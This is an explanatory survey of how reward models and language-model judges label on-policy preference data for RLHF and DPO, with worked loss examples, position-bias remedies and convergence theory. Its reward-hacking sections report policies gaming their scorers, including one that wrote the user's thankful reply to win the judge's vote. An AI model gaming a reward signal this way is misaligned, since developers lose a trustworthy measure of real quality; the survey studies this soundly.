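# Language Model Judges and Reward Models as Sources of On-Policy Preference Data

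## How preference data trains a language model

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which it learns from comparisons. A person or a model marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and a training algorithm then shifts the model being trained toward the better one. Developers rely on this stage for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tact. In the early systems, people made the comparisons. Now a reward model or a language model judge often makes them. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, while a judge reads both responses and picks one, sometimes with written reasons. The judge can be the same model that is being trained. The choice of labeller depends a good deal on how training uses the labels, so this section explains that first.

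### Imitation comes first

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. After the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about Jeb Bush, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

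Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model a bad response marked as bad. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the common training methods in one shared form, with a coefficient that sets how hard training pushes on each token. For supervised fine-tuning, that coefficient is 1 for every token, so training pushes equally hard on the tokens of a dull sentence and a brilliant one.

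### The preference pair

A preference pair supplies that missing information. It consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one themselves. A single ranking of several responses also produces many pairs. In OpenAI's early recipe, labellers typically ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and each ranking was split into all its possible pairs, so nine responses yielded 36.

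A preference pair records only which response was preferred, so a response that is barely better and one that is far better are recorded the same way.

### RLHF: fit a score, then train against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs to learn how to score responses, then trains the model to produce responses that score higher. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The release of ChatGPT later that year made the method famous.

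Supervised fine-tuning is the first phase. Next, developers fit the reward model. This is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r1 and r2, then

P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

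The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.7, the difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that a labeller would pick the first response about 62% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters and a single score has no meaning on its own.

Training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0.97 if the labeller preferred the second. In the latter case, the update raises the second response's score and lowers the first's.

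The last phase trains the language model itself, now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model (the reference model). According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

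Two algorithms are common in this phase. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes tokens more likely when they lead to a better outcome than a second trained network predicted, and less likely when they lead to a worse one. It also caps how much any single update can gain by moving the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average. A standard RLHF run with PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the predicting network. GRPO needs less memory because it does without the predicting network, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the policy.

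### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It starts from the same objective as RLHF.

For any reward function, one can write down the policy that maximises the RLHF objective exactly. That ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

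r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible response, so in practice it is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, both responses in a pair share the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between scores. Z(x) therefore cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

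L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first term inside σ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The constant β, which is the same as in the RLHF penalty, sets how strongly the method ties the policy to the reference model.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred response four times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ is about 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

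DPO's update is largest on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, and a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability moves to responses that appear nowhere in the data, and says that the practical effect is not well understood.

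### Who wrote the responses, and when did the labels arrive?

DPO removes the reward model from the algorithm but still needs a labeller. In its original form, all the labelling happens before training starts. Developers sample pairs of responses from the reference model, have people mark the better response in each pair, and then train on that fixed set. In practice, developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from quite different models.

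People often confuse the distinction between on-policy and off-policy responses with the one between online and offline feedback. On-policy responses come from the current policy, while off-policy responses come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Online feedback consists of labels given to newly sampled responses during training, while offline feedback consists of labels collected before training.

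If someone samples pairs from their own model, sends them out for labelling, and trains on the results a month later, the feedback is offline. The responses are on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this strict view and counts such data as off-policy. Feedback can also be online while some responses are off-policy, if a training run mixes fresh pairs with stored ones, though that was rare when the paper was written.

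Other sources use "on-policy" more loosely. Wang and colleagues classify PPO as on-policy even though it reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and Lambert puts the term in quotation marks when describing a dataset in which only some of the responses came from the model being trained. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, split only the online methods into on-policy and off-policy. So when a paper describes its data as "on-policy", it helps to check how old the responses were.

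The table follows the classification by Guo and colleagues. Iterative DPO is DPO in rounds: sample from the current policy, label, train, and repeat.

| Method | Responses | Feedback | Usual labeller during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Off-policy | Offline | None; the labels already exist |
| Iterative DPO | On-policy at the start of each round | Online, once per round | Reward model |
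| RLHF (reinforcement learning phase) | On-policy | Online | Reward model |
| Online DPO | On-policy | Online | Language model judge |

The last column mostly reflects common practice rather than requirements. For example, a reward model can label pairs for online DPO by scoring both responses and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.

### Distribution shift

The age of the responses matters because a model that trains on one kind of text and then has to produce another may not carry over what it learned. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. In offline DPO, there is an initial shift if a different model wrote the dataset, and a gradual one as the policy moves away from its starting point. To show that the initial shift is real, Guo and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-2 Large, a small older model, gave to its own summaries and to summaries by Google's PaLM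 2-S. It gave clearly higher probability to its own.

RLHF avoids this problem for the policy, which always trains on its own fresh output, but the reward model has a similar problem. Developers train it on responses from an earlier model and then usually freeze it. As the policy continues to train, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like its own training data.

The reward model can be refitted during training. The AI company Anthropic did roughly that in an early RLHF project that Wang and colleagues describe, collecting new human comparisons and retraining its models about once a week. This makes the pipeline more complicated and expensive.

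### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains a higher score from its judge or reward model without becoming better. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are unhelpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them.

A policy that hacks its reward has improved at the task it was trained on, which was to score highly, but that task was not quite the one the developers intended. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task.

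Anthropic researchers showed this effect by splitting their preference data in half, fitting one reward model to each half, and training policies against only one of the two. Early in training, the policy's scores rose on both reward models. At high scores the two diverged, and past roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the held-out one. Larger reward models were considerably more robust.

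One response is to avoid learned scores wherever possible. DeepSeek trained the reasoning skills of its R1 model mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and kept neural reward models out of that stage because it feared they would be hacked. But the final stage also had to cover helpfulness and safety, which have no answer key, so DeepSeek brought preference-based rewards back in.

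### How researchers score the result

Most experiments in this field report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a grader prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two models are tied, but the figure means little unless the reader knows which model was the opponent. AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed baseline on about 800 instructions. Arena-Hard does the same on several hundred harder prompts drawn from real users. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and graders usually score the responses out of ten, though they can also compare two models' responses directly.

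On all three benchmarks, the grader is usually a language model. This is cheap, but it is a weakness in any study of judges, because a policy trained by one language model is then graded by another. Guo and colleagues used different models for labelling and grading, to lower the risk that the policy scored well only because it had learned its labeller's preferences. They also measured how often their grader, Gemini Pro, agreed with people on three tasks, and the average was about 70%. Both language models and people tend to favour longer responses, so a policy can sometimes raise its win rate just by writing more. A gap of a few points on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

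### The labelling problem

Collecting fresh responses and labels during training avoids the staleness of a fixed dataset, and there is evidence that it also produces better models. But it requires a lot of labelling. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which used some 256,000 samples. Human labellers can't label that many fast enough to keep up with training. A reward model can, but it was trained on preferences between older responses. A language model judge can too, and it has no preference data of its own to go stale, but its labels are only as good as the model that produces them.

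## How a pairwise judge labels a model's own responses

When a language model judge supplies the labels for online DPO, training repeats a short loop thousands of times. Guo and colleagues lay it out as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed pool.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current policy.
3. Insert the prompt and both responses into a judging template, and have the judge say which response is better.
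4. Mark that response as preferred and the other as rejected.
5. Apply one DPO update, then return to the first step with the updated policy.

Training runs process many prompts at once. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on batches of 192 prompts, sampling two new responses to each. The sampling has to be somewhat random, or the two responses would be identical.

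Suppose the prompt is a question about who designed a small railway bridge. In the first response, the policy answers "I don't know" and suggests the county archive. In the second, it confidently names an engineer and a year.

### Reading the verdict from two tokens

A judging template is text with gaps for the prompt and the two responses. Raychev and colleagues tell the judge that two models received the same instruction, label the responses A and B, and allow only two outputs, one for each letter.

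The simplest way to get the verdict is to let the judge write its answer and look for the letter. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes anything, and these probabilities also show how close the decision was. Suppose that, at the point where the letter belongs, the judge gives A a probability of 0.56 and B a probability of 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives

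P(A) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70.

Guo and colleagues read their judge's preferences this way, but with the tokens "1" and "2" instead of letters. The method takes little compute because the judge doesn't have to generate any text.

The shortcut of comparing the two verdict tokens is unreliable when the judge would have started its reply with something else. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested small open-weight judges that were asked for exactly one character. On a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the shortcut mostly picked whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses in 924 such pairs changed which one it preferred 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge could write out its answer. Accuracy barely differed between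 the two methods in most conditions because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs either way, so the pairs would get little better than random labels in a training run.

*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a template that makes this less likely. The template includes the start of the judge's answer and ends just before the letter, so A or B is the natural next token. Villuri and colleagues mention this kind of prefilling as a plausible remedy but did not test it.

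### Why the judge answers twice

Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the template. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, while choosing at random would change it in about half.

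Some judges favour the response shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at three judges that mostly did so. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest lean, choosing the second position in 87% of the cases where order affected its verdict.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is worst when the two responses are close in quality. This is a particular concern for on-policy data because both responses come from the same model at the same stage of training.

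The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the results. In the bridge example, the first response gets 0.70 when it appears as A and 0.54 when it appears as B. Its average is 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for the second response, so the first response is labeled as preferred.

In that case the judge picked the same response both times. The table adds two pairs on which it did not.

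| First response's probability when shown first | When shown second | Average | Label from averaging | Label if both orders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 | First preferred | First preferred |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.575 | First preferred | Pair discarded |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.47 | Second preferred | Pair discarded |

Guo and colleagues average the probabilities from the two response orders, as do Lee and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues instead count each order as one vote and discard pairs whose votes cancel. Their code counts an unreadable verdict as zero, so a pair with one valid vote and one unreadable one stays in the training data.

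There is a good argument for averaging if the judge's lean is constant in log-odds. The judge's log-odds of preferring the first response, log(p / (1 − p)), are then s + b when that response is in the favoured position and s − b when it is not, where s is the preference based on content and b is the lean. The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when s is above zero, however large b is. In the table's second row, s is about 0.38 and b about 1.0, so averaging recovers a mild preference that the lean had hidden. Discarding loses every pair on which the lean outweighs the preference.

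In practice the lean varies from pair to pair, and a small s may be noise. An average of 0.575 is weak evidence, but DPO treats the resulting label the same as one from an average of 0.99. Discarding pairs on which the two orders disagree removes many of these doubtful labels. In *Rehearse* (2026), judges predicted which changes to a research project would work, and counting only verdicts that were the same in both orders cut the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 points to 1.7.

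Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order of the responses leaves less training data. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, a small study of Chinese essay writing, Qian (2026) judged 382 pairs in both orders and kept the 307 on which the verdicts agreed. Discarding also changes the mix of training pairs, since close calls are the most likely to be dropped.

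### From the label to the update

The labelled pair now enters the DPO loss. The scaled margin, meaning the whole expression inside σ, starts at 0, where the loss is 0.693. If training raises the margin to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.474.

With β at 0.1, a scaled margin of 0.5 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. This change is spread over many tokens. If the preferred response is 200 tokens long and accounts for all of the change, each of its tokens becomes about 2.5% more likely on average.

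In an online run, the policy usually trains on a given pair only briefly, so most of this movement comes from updates on other, similar pairs. Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, the loss on a new pair no longer starts at exactly 0.693.

The pair depends on the policy's weights, because slightly different weights would have produced different responses and perhaps a different label. Guo and colleagues ignore this dependence by treating the responses and the label as fixed data and computing the gradient only through the response probabilities in the loss. Training therefore doesn't need gradients from the judge, which can be any model that outputs a preference label.

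A wrong label trains the policy toward the worse response. At a scaled margin of 0.5, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, and the update reduces the margin. Raychev and colleagues show that the flip changes the gradient by β times the gradient of the pair's unscaled margin. The size of this change varies from pair to pair, and so does the harm. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train different policies if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

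### Before the verdict or after it

Language models write from left to right, so a rationale can affect the verdict only if it comes first. In the template from *RM-OPD* (2026), the judge compares the responses on the criteria that matter for the question, such as correctness or safety, and then gives its choice. The probability of each verdict therefore depends on the whole rationale. If the judge writes that no source supports the engineer's name in the second response, that observation can change the verdict, as can a mistake in the rationale. Because the rationale is randomly sampled, a second run may produce a different verdict.

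Lee and colleagues have the judge write the letter before the rationale, so the rationale can't change that verdict. Training on rationales can still help, because a judge that learns to produce the right letter followed by good reasons may get better at weighing the responses before it writes the letter. In their tests, adding rationales to the training data raised the judge's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.0%. During labelling, the judge can stop after the letter, so this improvement requires no extra computation at that stage.

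Asking an untrained judge for a rationale after its verdict can also shift the verdict itself, because the request changes the prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the possible arrangements of verdict and critique for judges that check one response at a time against a list of criteria. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best-scoring policy in 12 of 16 settings, though many of the gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The advantage was clearest with a weak 3-billion-parameter judge. They suggest that writing a poor critique first may worsen a weak judge's verdict.

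### Changing the preference by changing the prompt

The template sets part of a judge's standards, and developers can edit it. Lee and colleagues write separate templates for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Under the honesty template, an assistant should state its uncertainty openly and hedge on subjects it doesn't know well, so the bridge response that admits ignorance should win. Under a template about giving useful and engaging information, the response that names an engineer might win instead. The judge compares the pair under each principle, and the response that wins more comparisons becomes the preferred one. The average probability breaks ties.

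Guo and colleagues tested how much such edits change the policy. In one run they told the judge to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality, and in another to prefer short responses outright. The policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 in the first run and 40 in the second. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, though the lowest was still slightly above the starting model's 3.19. With a reward model, the same change would have required new preference labels and a new round of training.

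Early in their experiments, the policy learned to hack the reward by writing the user's next message, in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. They fixed this by adding a one-sentence instruction to the template for the judge to count such responses as unhelpful.

However, some of a judge's preferences are not in the template, and swapping the order of the responses does not correct a preference for a certain length or style. Qian's judge chose the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts were consistent. After training on 240 of these pairs, the policy wrote essays with a median length of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses partly fixed the problem. The policy had only 0.6 billion parameters, but the loop has no step that would catch this kind of problem in a larger one.

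### Prompted judges, trained judges and self-judges

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L as a prompted judge, giving it instructions through the template without training it for the task. Any capable model can serve as the judge, including one much stronger than the policy.

Developers train judges on labelled preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct letter is enough for a judge that outputs only a verdict. A judge that also writes its reasoning needs another method, because the data rarely include a rationale to imitate. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant approach as reinforcement learning in which the judge writes its reasoning and verdict, then receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can receive full reward with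 bad reasoning.

A self-judge is the policy or a frozen copy of it. Lee and colleagues first train one model to both generate responses and judge them, then use a frozen copy of it as the judge. DPO already requires this copy as its reference model, so using it as the judge takes no extra memory.

All of these judges can also work pointwise, scoring a single response, such as 7 out of 10, without comparing it to another. To label a pair, the judge scores each response separately, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response. But similar responses tend to get the same score. In an example from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, six of eight responses score 0.8, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, which contain no preference for DPO to learn.

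In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when training agents to plan trips and write research reports. As the policy improved, its responses became more alike and their scores moved closer together. Scores for the same response, when it was scored repeatedly, varied about as much as scores for different responses. Comparing responses directly can detect small differences that are lost when each response is scored separately.

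Pointwise judging avoids the problem of which response comes first, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found across six judges and four datasets that the order of the scoring options in the prompt also affects the result.

### Ranking more than two responses

A policy can produce eight responses to a prompt as easily as two. Using them all is simple with a reward model, which scores each response once. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the preference pair, and the wide gap between their scores makes the label more likely to be right. However, an overrated response is more likely to get the top score than a fairly rated one, so this method tends to select the reward model's mistakes.

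A pairwise judge doesn't score responses individually, so they can't be sorted by score to choose pairs. One option is to pick pairs at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this with using the policy's own probabilities to pick the pairs that should be most informative. Picking pairs this way barely improved the win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

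The judge can find the best response by running a tournament. In a round robin, every response is compared with every other, and its score is the share of opponents it beats. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) handles position bias by judging each pair in both orders. A response that wins both times gets one point, and if the results differ, each response gets half a point. The totals give a full ranking, so the top and bottom responses can form a DPO pair. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses each response's win rate as its reward in GRPO.

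In a knockout, the winner of each match advances and the loser drops out. This finds a winner with far fewer comparisons but doesn't identify the worst response. With eight responses, a second bracket among the four first-round losers, in which the loser of each match advances, can find the worst one and brings the total to ten comparisons. Both brackets assume a consistent judge. A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the winner depends on which responses are matched first.

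| Method for eight responses | Comparisons | Judge calls with both orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | None; eight separate scores | None | Full ranking |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | Full ranking |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | Best response only |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | Approximate ranking |

A random draw can also pit the two best responses against each other in the first round. *ArenaRL*, by Zhang and colleagues, addresses this with seeding. The policy writes one response by always taking its most likely next token, and the judge compares each of the other responses with that one. The results set the bracket so that strong responses meet late. On travel-planning tasks, policies trained with this scheme reached an average win rate of 32.5%, against 32.9% for the full round robin. A double-elimination format with random seeding needed about as many comparisons as the seeded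 bracket and reached 30.2%. With only 250 test tasks, the two-point gap between those two formats could be chance. There is no sign that skipping half of the round robin's comparisons did harm.

All of these formats must wait for the slowest response. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) avoids much of the wait by comparing each new response, as soon as it is complete, with three that are already there. Because a response that happens to be compared with weak opponents would have an inflated win rate, the method instead fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which account for the opponents' strength.

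## What theory says about fresh responses and judges' verdicts

Sampling and judging new responses throughout training takes much more compute than training on a fixed dataset. Some arguments for doing it concern the responses, and these apply equally whether a language model judge or a reward model labels them. The others concern the labels: how much harm wrong labels do, whether a comparison can capture something that a score can't, and whether a model learns anything new by judging itself.

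### Coverage

Theorists use the term "coverage" to mean how well the sampled responses vary in the ways that distinguish the ideal policy from others. Suppose the ideal policy would admit ignorance about obscure railway bridges, and the current policy does so once in ten thousand responses. Almost every sampled pair then contains two confident guesses, so labelling these pairs gives almost no information about whether admitting ignorance is better. Once the policy admits ignorance in one response out of twenty, the same number of labels is far more useful.

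Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this intuition for a simplified policy. The probability it gives a response, relative to the starting policy, depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights learned in training. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that some choice of weights gives the ideal policy, and that the labeller's choices follow the true preference probabilities. Their coverage number C compares how much the features vary under the ideal policy with how much they vary in the sampled responses, along the direction in feature space where the samples fall furthest short. A large C means that some important feature hardly varies in the samples.

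The argument then runs as follows:

1. A learner that samples only from the starting policy can't, in the worst case, shrink its error faster than √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about C/ε² pairs.
2. An online learner trains on a first batch of about C pairs. This moves the weights closer to the ideal ones, and policies near the ideal have better coverage.
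3. The next batch comes from the improved policy, so it is more informative. Each round cuts the error by a constant factor, and about ln(R/ε) rounds are enough, where R bounds the initial distance from the ideal weights.

The online total is the larger of C·ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, the offline learner needs a million pairs and the online learner about 46,000, ignoring constants. But both need roughly C pairs before they learn much, so fresh sampling can't make up for a policy that almost never writes a good response.

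This theorem does not favour a judge over a reward model. If the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones. Kim and colleagues also prove a result that favours reward models. Training on differences between scores, instead of on labels, makes the error fall as 1/n rather than 1/√n, down to a floor that depends on the reward model's own error.

That faster rate did not produce a better policy in their experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a 32.0% win rate on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the grader's preference for long responses. Three rounds of on-policy DPO, with labels chosen by a reward model, raised this to 45.4%. A variant that trained on the reward model's preference probabilities reached 44.0%, and off-policy DPO reached 41.3%.

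### Is coverage the whole explanation?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a set of pairs in place of human raters. The offline runs trained a policy directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses. Both used the same loss, a close relative of DPO. The online runs had no extra information about the raters' preferences, yet they reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets.

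The researchers then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. The shuffled set had the same coverage as the online run, but on most datasets the new policy was barely better than one trained offline in the ordinary way. Training on pairs from the final, strong online policy didn't help much either. In the simplified setting of Kim and colleagues, those pairs should be close to ideal training data, so coverage alone can't explain the advantage of online training in real networks.

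Part of the gap between shuffled and online data seems to come from the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy just to imitate the preferred response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Most of their policies had only 770 million parameters, and larger policies narrowed the gap on two of three tasks.

A little staleness did no harm in these experiments. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much is tolerable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy of the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. A reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt. The offline run, which used only the starting model's responses, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 27.3% to 53.2%. Updating the copy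 every ten steps gave 81.6%, and updating it at every step gave 83.1%. On a mathematics test, where a program checked the answers, even updating the copy every 100 steps matched fully online training.

So most of the benefit doesn't require strictly on-policy data. This matters because judges are slow, and a developer can have a judge label ten steps' worth of responses in parallel.

### When fresh responses are the wrong choice

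Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each, using either the model's own responses or responses from a public dataset. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled all the responses, so only their origin differed. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

| Model | Start | One off-policy round | One on-policy round | Two off-policy rounds | Off-policy, then on-policy |
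|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 had already been through preference training, and its own responses were about three times as effective as the public ones. Zephyr had not been through preference training. The public responses worked better for it in the first round, but its own worked much better in the second. Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller prefers and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. This fits the coverage theory, in which the starting policy must at least occasionally produce useful responses. The Phi-2 differences are only a point or two and may be noise.

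### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Take a pair in which one response really is better, and let m be its unscaled margin: how much more the policy has come to favour that response over the other since training began. With a correct label, the DPO loss is −log σ(βm), and its gradient is −β σ(−βm) ∇m. A wrong label swaps the responses and gives +β σ(βm) ∇m. If the labeller is right with probability q, independently on each pair, the expected gradient is

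−β (q − σ(βm)) ∇m.

At the start of training, m is zero and σ(βm) is one half, so this equals (2q − 1) times the gradient from a correct label. The gradient is therefore 0.32 of its full size when the labeller is 66% accurate and 0.36 when it is 68% accurate. The number of pairs needed for an equally clear signal is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², so the less accurate labeller needs roughly 27% more pairs.

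Under the same formula, the expected gradient reaches zero and training stops when σ(βm) equals q. This happens at a scaled margin of 0.66 for the first labeller and 0.75 for the second. Independent errors therefore weaken the training signal and limit the margin the policy learns, but they don't reverse the signal's direction. More data can offset much of this effect.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of ordinary pairs, which make up four fifths of the data. In the remaining fifth, the worse response is a confident invention, such as a made-up engineer for the railway bridge, and the judge is right only 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 66%. But the multiplier is now 0.5 on the ordinary pairs and −0.4 on the rest, so training teaches the policy to invent facts, and more data reinforces this.

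As the policy invents more often, such pairs become more common. If they grow to half of the data, the judge's accuracy falls to 52.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs would not reveal this drop. Tang and colleagues observed a similar decline in their smaller preference model, which agreed less and less with the 11-billion-parameter one as the policy moved away from the original data. Reward models and judges are both vulnerable to this, and which makes fewer exploitable mistakes is an empirical question.

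### Accurate scores can still teach slowly

Accuracy isn't enough when training uses the scores themselves, as PPO and GRPO do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the current policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses.

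A policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. For example, a model with scores from −1 to 1 might give −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, and between 0.90 and 0.91 to everything the policy does write. The policy then gains almost nothing by switching from a poor response to a good one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over the policy's own responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

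They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks responses almost entirely wrong. This can happen because the inaccurate model may still give a high score to one good response, which the policy can learn to repeat. Reward variance also depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy can work poorly for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

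These theorems don't cover DPO, which uses only the label and ignores how far apart the scores are. Pairwise verdicts have a similar effect in GRPO when each response's reward is its win rate against the others. If a judge ranks eight responses consistently, their win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, however similar the responses are. In theory, this is an advantage over a reward model whose scores bunch together, provided that the small differences are real.

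### Preferences that no score can represent

The cycles that can upset a judge's tournament, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can't arise with a reward model, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. To see how a judge might produce one, consider three responses and three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
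| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever response wins on more criteria, as in the multi-principle scheme of Lee and colleagues, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without making any mistake. This happens when A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle among people whose individual rankings are consistent.

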